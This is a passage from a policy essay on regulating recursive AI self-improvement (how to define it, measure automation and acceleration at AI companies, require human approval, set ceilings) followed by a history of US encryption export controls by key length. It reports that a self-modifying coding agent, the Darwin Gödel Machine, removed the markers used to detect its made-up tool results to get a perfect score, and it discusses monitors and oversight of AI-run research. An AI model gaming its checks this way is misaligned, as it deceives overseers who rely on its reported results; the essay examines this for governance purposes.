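Greenblatt disputes the comparison with AlphaZero as well. Programs took many years to get from ordinary to superhuman play in chess and Go. Greenblatt estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best players would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. A simple central idea does not guarantee fast progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took years of research.

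Another reason to expect intermediate stages is that evolution works by small steps that are each useful. The brain therefore probably contains many separate improvements, and a copy with only some of them should still be able to do something. Byrnes answers that an early brain-like system would attract little attention or money if it could only do what language models already do, so its progress could go unnoticed until the last stage.

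A new idea could reach its full strength quickly if people make most of the available improvements soon after finding it. Byrnes finds some support for this in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) draws on Gundlach and colleagues to argue that, apart from the transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of tests but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), more efficient code (2.5 times) and better data (8 times).

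Byrnes calls this weak evidence, and the same history supports the other side too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage depended on large computers, so only a few companies could benefit fully and outsiders could see the growth coming. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether the next paradigm will need scale. Byrnes's estimate rests on a view of what the brain computes that he does not defend in the essay, and no working system yet supports it.

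Events have also weakened one part of the argument. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as a search engine, but AI already leads some of Anthropic's research. To show that a simple idea can stay hidden, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. A brain-like method that needs little compute may still exist, and if it does, AI might help somebody find it sooner.

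### Whether AI researchers shorten the lag

AI can speed up some of the steps between a method's publication and its use in a leading system more than others. Agents can read thousands of neglected papers, write the code to test each idea and tune the promising ones. They can do little about the weeks or months that a large training run takes, or about a shortage of chips for experiments. Suppose a method needs 18 months of research and engineering and then a 6-month training run. If AI makes the research and engineering three times as fast, the total time only halves, from 24 months to 12.

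If every lag in the record had been half as long, regulators who reviewed a list of banned methods every three years would have missed about two of the five methods on average, up from one. Those who reviewed it every five years would have missed three. Regulators would have had to review the list twice as often to do as well as they would have with the actual lags.

The effect would be greatest for methods that need little computation, because no long training run would limit the pace. It would also be greater for conversions of existing models than for new models trained from scratch. The lags are measured only from publication. If a company's agents invent a method and the company uses it without publishing, outsiders may not learn of it until the model appears, or later.

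No measurement yet shows that AI has shortened these lags. Moonshot's linear attention reached Kimi K3 in nine months, which suggests that AI may have shortened them, but the company was adapting an established idea for its own model. Ban RSI's rule would partly address the problem by keeping stronger models out of this research.

### Where a ban would push research

A ban makes the permitted alternatives more attractive to researchers and investors, including ones that nobody understands well. Byrnes thinks public campaigns already have this effect because they focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says that nearly all the researchers he considers most dangerous describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" or "robustness", and that most of them are sincere.

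No country has banned a major AI method, so the evidence on how developers would respond is indirect. American export controls kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying the best chips, and it responded with more efficient methods, including a mixture of experts and a compressed form of attention. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Restrictions can therefore redirect research, but DeepSeek mostly improved methods that were already public. This suggests that developers would turn first to the nearest substitute for a banned method, such as evolution strategies in place of reinforcement learning, and only later to something as uncertain as brain-like AI.

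Even the closest substitute for ordinary transformers may be harder to supervise. Banning transformers could encourage developers to use designs that write down less of their reasoning, including text diffusion. Safety researchers would also lose some of the benefit of their years studying transformers.

On the other hand, a ban could reduce the total amount of research. Investors pay for large data centres because language models already earn money, and many would not pay as much for a method that might never work. Engineers who know how to train transformers would also need time to learn a different method. But in Byrnes's scenario, a few people with cheap equipment would not need the investors.

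What developers turn to next also depends on what the ban leaves open. A ban on neuralese would push them towards models whose reasoning people can read, and a ban on long-term planning agents would favour imitators and systems like Scientist AI. Some of these alternatives are also poorly understood, but their designers at least chose them for safety. A ban on transformers or on all RL would not favour safer methods, so developers would choose among the remaining ones mainly by performance. An approved list could prevent this for medium-sized and large training runs, provided it included safer methods as well as excluding dangerous ones.

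## Whether self-improvement can be told apart from ordinary AI research

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not have to name an architecture, so a new paradigm would not automatically escape it. But inspectors would have to tell RSI apart from the research that AI companies do every day, and people disagree about what the term covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) counts only a process that runs "without human involvement". Nobody has achieved RSI in this narrower sense, but the largest companies have arguably begun RSI as the Institute describes it.

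### Five activities with one name

A model can change its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, write study notes about it and train on the notes. They then tested it with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. They kept the notes that raised its score and trained the model to write more like them. This kind of training, in which a model imitates its own successes, can replace reinforcement learning (RL). The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on notes it wrote once it had practised writing them. It tended to forget older passages as it learned new ones.

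A model can also rewrite its scaffold while its weights stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that does this. The agent reads records of its own failures, edits its own code, and takes a programming test. The researchers keep working versions in an archive, and any of them can be the starting point for a new version. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop making up the results of tools it had not run. One version removed the markers they used to detect made-up results, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

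AI can tune the chips and code that developers use for training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece from 虎嗅网 about AI that builds itself, recounts that Google DeepMind has applied AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a smaller version of this task: speeding up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

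AI can run experiments for the next model. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computation. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct.

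The last activity is a loop with no human in it. AI would choose the research goals, do the work, judge the results and decide when to train its successor. No company has reported doing this.

Self-modification is one of the traits listed in Sanders and Casar's bill. A ban on models that modify themselves would most clearly cover the note-writing model and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which are academic experiments. It might not cover AlphaEvolve or Anthropic's agents, because they improve other programs and models, although such work matters much more at the frontier. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly distinguishes "hard" RSI, in which a system redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals, from "easy" RSI, in which AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI. Companies are moving towards the easy kind.

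### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. If it is a single model, Claude does not improve itself by helping to build the next Claude. If it is the whole company, including its staff and chips, every successful AI company has been improving itself since it was founded. A legislator might choose something in between, such as one developer's family of models. But a start-up could then rent Claude to build a rival model without any family having improved itself.

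The simplest solution is to drop the requirement that a system improve itself and regulate the use of AI to develop more capable AI, whoever owns either system. Ban RSI's proposal already does this. That wording covers much ordinary work, so the law needs another way to separate acceptable research from dangerous research.

Salvaggio suggests looking at the signal that replaces human judgement, and quotes the view that every improvement loop assumes such a signal exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a programming test and AlphaEvolve on automatic scores. Such signals work well for code, because a computer can check whether a program runs, but no similar check can show whether a research question is worth asking.

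Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and carried out their own studies, which the papers' human authors graded. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research, because they ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This fits with the success of Anthropic's 97% experiment, in which people supplied the question and the scoring. It also suggests that the human contribution most worth monitoring is the choice of goals and measures, which takes people very little time.

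Even this may not last. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's choice above the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better, but the trend is still informative.

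### How far companies have automated the work

Measures of automation can differ widely, even within one company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, but it led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. A law that applied once AI did "most of the work" would cover Anthropic by the first measure but not by the second.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on these measurements, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into 378 detailed types, and rated each type from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude had not reached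 AL5 on any of the work, but more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI. Claude studied how staff carried out each task and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so a regulator would want somebody else to check them.

Google DeepMind's figures point to less automation. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A regulator can evidently learn little from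 the label "recursive self-improvement" about how much work people still do.

Measuring how much automation speeds up research is even harder. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), of the evaluator METR, calculated that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree. In a March survey, the median Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the company put to its staff and how long they spent answering it.

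It is also hard to measure by experiment how much AI speeds up developers. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced developers take 19% longer on their tasks. METR (2026) tried to update this result, but it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI probably sped developers up by then, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

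The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

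METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On these figures, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

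Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index covers well-specified tasks, which Salvaggio says models are trained for directly. Some sceptics doubt that any of this is a turning point. Giansiracusa, quoted by Scientific American, sees AI "continuing to progress" and thinks that progress may or may not speed up. METR's assessment is still good evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal charge that depended on the exact rate.

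### Requiring human approval of each step

A law could allow AI to do research as long as a person approved each step. But an engineer who approved 1,000 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day would have less than 29 seconds for each. That is enough time to reject an obvious blunder but not to understand a subtle change to a training program, so the engineer would comply with the law while exercising very little control.

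Limiting approvals to 20 a day would make each one more meaningful, but it would also stop most current work. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At 29 seconds each, approving all of them would have taken about 8 million hours, or a month's work for 50,000 people. Anthropic relies on software instead. According to IT之家, one monitor blocks about one action in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

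The law would therefore have to require approval of something larger, such as each training run. A person might then have time to study the plan, but one approval would cover thousands of decisions that no person had seen. The engineer might also rely on another AI to check the changes. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If the engineer accepts Claude's verdict without checking it, the AI is making the decisions even though a person approves each change.

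A better rule would test the engineer's review. An inspector could secretly add 20 faulty changes to the thousand the engineer is given and count how many they reject. This would show whether the engineer was exercising any control, without anyone having to decide whether the project counted as recursive self-improvement.

### Setting a limit on acceleration

A law could instead apply when research speeds up by more than a set amount. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has such a threshold. It rates self-improvement as a "Critical" risk if a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keep this up for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet the threshold. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

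The speed test would take effect late. If "several months" means three, the company could build about three generations at the faster pace before it met the definition. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the danger of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. The same criticism applies to a threshold as high as fivefold.

Anthropic's own threshold is a twofold speed-up, and people already disagree about whether the company has crossed it. The company told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a related early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's confidence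 interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a court deciding whether the company had crossed the threshold would have to choose between values below and above two.

The law would also have to specify what must double. Cotra treats progress as the product of more computation and better algorithms, and assumes that researchers' labour and experimental computation matter about equally in finding better algorithms. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so if AI makes researchers four times as productive, algorithms improve twice as fast. If computation and algorithms each provide half of normal progress and computation grows as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. A company in this position would have passed a twofold limit on labour, reached one on algorithms, and stayed below one on overall progress.

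A rule that measured only the speed of progress would treat a sudden discovery by people as RSI, even if no AI had helped to make it. For example, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic avoids this problem by asking whether AI's contribution to the research is a plausible cause of the acceleration, but causes are much harder to establish than speed. Failing to detect RSI is more dangerous. AI could do all of a company's research while a shortage of chips kept progress at its usual pace, and a rule that measured only speed would not apply until the company bought more chips.

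Acceleration also does not show that the process will sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first stage, but limited computation could still weaken the second. A rate limit could therefore stop a company whose acceleration was about to end anyway, though supporters of a ban would probably accept that risk.

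### Fixing a ceiling at today's models

Ban RSI would let companies use today's models for AI research but not stronger ones. Applying this rule would mean comparing two models rather than deciding what counts as RSI, but that comparison can miss improvements made outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% by improving its scaffold, with the same underlying model. A limit on models would allow the improved agent, while a limit on whole systems could make it illegal for a company to write a better scaffold for a permitted model.

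Testing whole systems is more sensible, because the scaffold contributes to the speed of research. But regulators would have to retest whenever the scaffold changed, and good tests are running out. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest its tests could then measure. Regulators would find it very hard to enforce a ceiling above the range of the tests.

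The rule also requires safeguards that recognise when someone asks a stronger model for help with AI research. Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026, when it made its new Claude models less effective at "frontier LLM development", including work on pre-training pipelines and chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so it evidently thought that software could separate such requests from other programming. That estimate does not show how many requests the filter would miss or wrongly restrict.

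Customers could not see when the measure was operating. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, but it also means that a hospital engineer whose harmless request triggers the filter won't notice and can't complain. A legal ceiling would need some way to appeal.

### Forbidding particular arrangements

Another approach is to look at how a company arranges the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of the Institute for Security and Technology's series on the subject, Jackson asks which arrangements call for stronger safeguards than routine AI development. The Institute acknowledges that people do not yet agree on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

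虎嗅网's opinion piece proposes five levels of regulation:

| What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research assistance | No extra restrictions |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and records of the work |
| Proposing its own hypotheses and changing its structure | Limits on resources and access, and outside tests |
| Most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
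| Full RSI | No unsupervised development, and international assessment of every experiment |

AlphaEvolve is a borderline case. When it speeds up Gemini's training code, it optimises towards a fixed goal, so it belongs on the second level. But Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the work also helps to build AlphaEvolve's successor. A ban on any closed loop would cover it even though it saves only 1% of training time, whereas the five levels would require only isolation and records. These lighter requirements seem about right for a system that cannot choose its own goals. If its engineers let it decide which parts of the training process to redesign, it would move up a level.

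The proposal also separates the steps of the loop, so the system that suggests an improvement does not judge the result. This would prevent the Darwin Gödel Machine's tampering with the markers, provided the agent could not edit the code that checked its work. But a company could assign one copy of Claude to write the changes and another to judge them. Salvaggio notes that groups of agents usually consist of many instances with the same training, so the second copy might miss the same errors as the first. The law would have to specify how different the judge must be. It could require a model from another developer, or a person who sets the tests in advance and keeps them secret.

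Inspectors could check how research work is divided more easily than how fast it progresses, because records show which system proposed a change, which one tested it and who could reject it. Companies would have to keep those records honestly, and a ban would still need a measure like Anthropic's 26% to distinguish AI that does some of the research from AI that does "most" of it.

### What a new paradigm would change

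None of these boundaries mentions transformers or RL, but some still assume that AI works much as it does now. Requiring human approval only works if the system changes in separate steps that a person can review. A brain-like system that learned continuously might alter millions of connections every second, so a person could approve only its goals, its data and how long it ran. An acceleration limit works for any paradigm in principle, but a new paradigm could show no unusual progress until shortly before it became dangerous, as Byrnes expects.

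A capability ceiling could miss a new kind of AI if its tests underrate unfamiliar systems. Anthropic's June safeguards depend more directly on the kind of AI, because they apply to the development of large language models. A filter with that wording might let Claude help someone build a different kind.

Any development project needs somebody or something to choose its goals, propose changes and judge the results. Rules about how a company organizes its research should therefore last longest, provided they avoid terms such as "weights" and "scaffold".

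## What happened to encryption controls set by key length

Rules about how companies organise AI research are too new to show how well they last. Governments have regulated encryption, another fast-changing kind of software, for much longer. For most of the 1990s, the United States regulated it by key length. American companies could easily export products with short keys, but officials usually refused licences for those with longer ones.

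### What a key is

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each bit of the key is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every value, and each extra bit doubles the time this takes. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

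In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the American government had adopted in 1977. At that speed, trying every key would take:

- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, after about 6 seconds for a 40-bit key or 4.6 days for a 56-bit key. At the same speed, a full search would take six and a half years for 64-bit keys and about 10²⁰ years for 128-bit keys.

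These figures assume that every key is equally likely. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a Danish DES product whose users typed an eight-character key. If users chose only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ possible keys, or about 209 billion. EFF's machine could have tried them all in under three seconds, although the cipher's official key length was 56 bits.

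### From 40 bits to almost no limit

Until 1983 every export of encryption required an individual licence from the State Department, which treated it as a munition. In 1992 an agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, let companies export mass-market software under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys. The software also had to prevent users from changing the cipher or lengthening the key. The National Research Council found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

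The next limit came in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, a rule published on 30 December 1996. It allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they also promised to develop or sell "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by showing progress, and the arrangement would end after two years.

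In September 1998 Vice President Al Gore dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). That month the Bureau of Export Administration also published a rule, *Encryption Items* (1998), that allowed keys of any length for banks in certain countries.

On 2 and 3 December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on a common key-length limit of 56 bits for encryption in general and 64 bits for mass-market products. Previously they had controlled encryption with keys of any length unless an exemption applied, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters*. The new limit caused some confusion about whether 56-bit keys were controlled. A German government statement, reproduced in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), described controls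 on keys of "at least 56 bits", which would include DES, while the American regulations covered keys "in excess of 56-bits", which left DES out.

The White House announced a much larger change on 16 September 1999. The resulting rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption with any key length to foreign businesses and individuals, except in seven countries. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, though retail products did not. The 56-bit threshold remained in the control list, but it now mostly affected how much paperwork a company had to do.

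While officials were changing the limits, researchers were publicly breaking keys of the permitted lengths.

| Date | Change in the rules | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Easy export of 40-bit mass-market software | |
| Summer 1995 | | A French researcher finds a 40-bit key in 8 days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| January 1996 | | A student at MIT does the same in 8 days with one $83,000 computer |
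| December 1996 | 56 bits, in return for work on key recovery | |
| January 1997 | | A student at Berkeley finds a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations |
| June 1997 | | Volunteers find a 56-bit DES key after several months |
| July 1998 | | EFF's machine finds a DES key in 56 hours |
| September 1998 | 56 bits without key recovery | |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar limits of 56 and 64 bits | |
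| January 2000 | Any length for most private buyers | |

The 56-bit limit lost its credibility faster than ordinary progress in computers would suggest. The MIT student's computer tested about 10 keys a second per dollar. EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000, tested at least 360,000. That is a 36,000-fold improvement in two and a half years, enough to offset about 15 extra bits of key length. If speed per dollar had doubled every 18 months, the same improvement would have taken about 23 years. The comparison is rough because the two machines attacked different ciphers, but most of the gain came from building chips that only tested DES keys.

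### Why one number was not enough

DES is a symmetric cipher, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. Internet software also uses asymmetric ciphers, which encrypt with a public key and decrypt with a private one. It often uses them to agree on a symmetric key for the rest of the conversation. In RSA, the best-known asymmetric cipher, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. An attacker can work out the private key by finding those primes, which is much quicker than trying every possible private key.

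A 512-bit RSA key is far weaker than a 512-bit symmetric key. Elliptic-curve ciphers rely on a different mathematical problem from RSA. The best general attack on them needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so breaking a 112-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2⁵⁶ steps, comparable to searching for a 56-bit DES key. The January 2000 rule therefore set separate limits for each family of ciphers.

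| Family | Longest key below the general control | What an attacker has to do | First public break at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, such as DES | 56 bits | Try the keys | 1997 |
| RSA | 512 bits | Find two prime factors | 1999 |
| Elliptic-curve | 112 bits | Recover a secret multiplier | 2009 |

The key-length limits became outdated at different rates because mathematicians and engineers improved the attacks on each type of encryption separately. A team factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, five months before the new rule listed 512 bits as the RSA limit. The first public solution of a 112-bit elliptic-curve problem came about ten years later. Officials could compare the strength of different types of encryption only by using the best attacks known at the time.

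### Making secrecy from permitted parts

The American rules were lenient towards authentication, which shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Officials were concerned about secrecy because it stops intelligence agencies from reading what they intercept, but the same mathematics can provide both authentication and secrecy.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government allowed exports of one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. He wrote a small program, Snuffle, that could turn a hash function into a cipher, as Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The secrecy came from how the program used the hash function, so a company could export the hash function and let a foreign customer add the code that made it a cipher.

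*Chaffing and Winnowing* (1998), by Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, describes how to keep a message secret without encrypting it. The sender and recipient share a secret authentication key. The sender splits the message into numbered packets and attaches to each one a code calculated from the packet and the key. Only someone with the key can tell a valid code from a random number.

Suppose the message is the two bits 1 and 0. For the first bit, the sender transmits a packet containing 1 with a valid code and a packet containing 0 with a random number in place of the code. For the second bit, the packet containing 0 has the valid code and the packet containing 1 has a random number. The recipient checks the codes, discards the false packets (the "chaff") and reads 1, 0. An eavesdropper sees both a 1 and a 0 at each position and can't tell which is real. Someone without the key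 can add the chaff, so the message can be hidden even if the original sender didn't try to hide it.

This simple form of the method is inefficient. With a 32-bit packet number and a 64-bit code, the sender transmits 194 bits for every bit of message, though Rivest also described more efficient versions. The legal problem mattered more. In the 2000 text, the main control applied to products "performing any cryptographic function other than authentication or digital signature", and Rivest's method used only authentication. Officials could have answered that a program sold for hiding messages counts as encryption whatever technique it uses, but they would then have been regulating its purpose instead of its technique.

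Officials did close some gaps by extending the controls to products that the published regulations did not mention. The National Research Council reported that the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a socket where users could insert their own. It was hard to say which sockets should count, because a general-purpose socket can also accept a program for compressing or backing up files.

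This flexibility made decisions harder to predict. The National Research Council observes that companies facing a clear rule tend to do as much as it allows or design around it, while rules based on officials' judgement require companies to trust the officials. Companies that could not predict a decision were often cautious. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program mainly for authentication, removed all its cryptographic code to avoid trouble, including the authentication code that the rules were supposed to exempt.

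### Ciphers that were not on the list

Before the 1998 Wassenaar agreement, an unfamiliar cipher was controlled unless an exemption applied. The new list instead named the ciphers it controlled. It covered asymmetric ciphers only if their security rested on factoring or discrete logarithms, including the elliptic-curve type. A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, so cryptographers have developed ciphers based on other mathematics. Many rely on the difficulty of finding the shortest distance between any two points in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

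The United States added several of these new families to its control list on 23 May 2019 (Federal Register, 2019), following a 2018 Wassenaar decision. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of 'Emerging Technologies'* lists some of the rule's example ciphers, including Kyber, Frodo, NTRUEncrypt and SIKE. NTRUEncrypt dates from the 1990s, so the list had omitted a published method for about two decades. The omission probably did little harm, because most products combined an asymmetric cipher with a symmetric one that had a key longer than 56 bits, and so were already controlled.

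The 2019 entry named mathematical problems but set no key length. Learn Export Compliance's *BIS Announces Roll Out of New Regulations on Emerging Technologies* notes that methods for comparing the strength of the new ciphers with existing ones "are not settled". In 2022 two researchers broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core of an ordinary computer. The entry had covered SIKE's technique because it listed techniques without measuring their strength.

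### How much delay the controls bought

The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to help the government monitor and influence the companies making it. Officials never expected to stop strong encryption permanently. The National Research Council reports that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run. The eventual spread of strong encryption therefore does not by itself show that the policy failed.

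The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Encrypting with a separate program was less convenient, so fewer people did it. But Americans also used little encryption, although they could legally buy it in any strength. Lack of interest therefore explains some of the delay, and the Council did not estimate how much the controls added.

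The controls can hardly have delayed strong encryption for ordinary internet users by more than about five years, because web browsers with built-in encryption became common in the mid-1990s and the United States freed most encryption exports in January 2000. The actual delay was probably shorter, since foreign companies could have filled more of the gap and many people would have adopted encryption slowly anyway.

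The export controls barely delayed anyone determined to keep a secret. Major powers made their own ciphers. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free American program for encrypting email, spread abroad quickly after its release in 1991 despite the controls. It was hard to use, which limited the damage from the government's point of view. The National Research Council wrote that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might.

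The rules also weakened security inside the United States, where they did not formally apply. Netscape offered its browser as a free download with 40-bit encryption and as a boxed product with stronger encryption. Many more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Other companies sold one weak version everywhere to avoid the expense of marketing and supporting two.

### Why the government gave way

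A survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. According to Kehl and colleagues, a 1999 study at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption in nearly 70 countries, and judged their products about as good as American ones. An export ban does little good if customers can buy the same thing elsewhere, but foreign supply cannot fully explain when the government lifted the controls. The December 1996 rule expressly excluded foreign supply as a reason to lift them, and the government kept the restrictions for three more years.

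Foreign competition also gave companies a strong commercial argument against the controls. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that export controls would cost the United States $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. That estimate is uncertain. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had put the affected market at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year, but could not estimate its size to within a factor of 100. Politicians may still have found the warnings persuasive while the technology industry was growing quickly.

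Jarvis and Martin studied the failure of key escrow, the forerunner of key recovery. They interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute, including former officials, and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's chief lawyer, told them that nobody had looked closely at whether the fear was justified. Their finding is also good but indirect evidence about the export limits on key length, because the same companies lobbied against both policies and the government had used longer keys as a reward for cooperating on key recovery.

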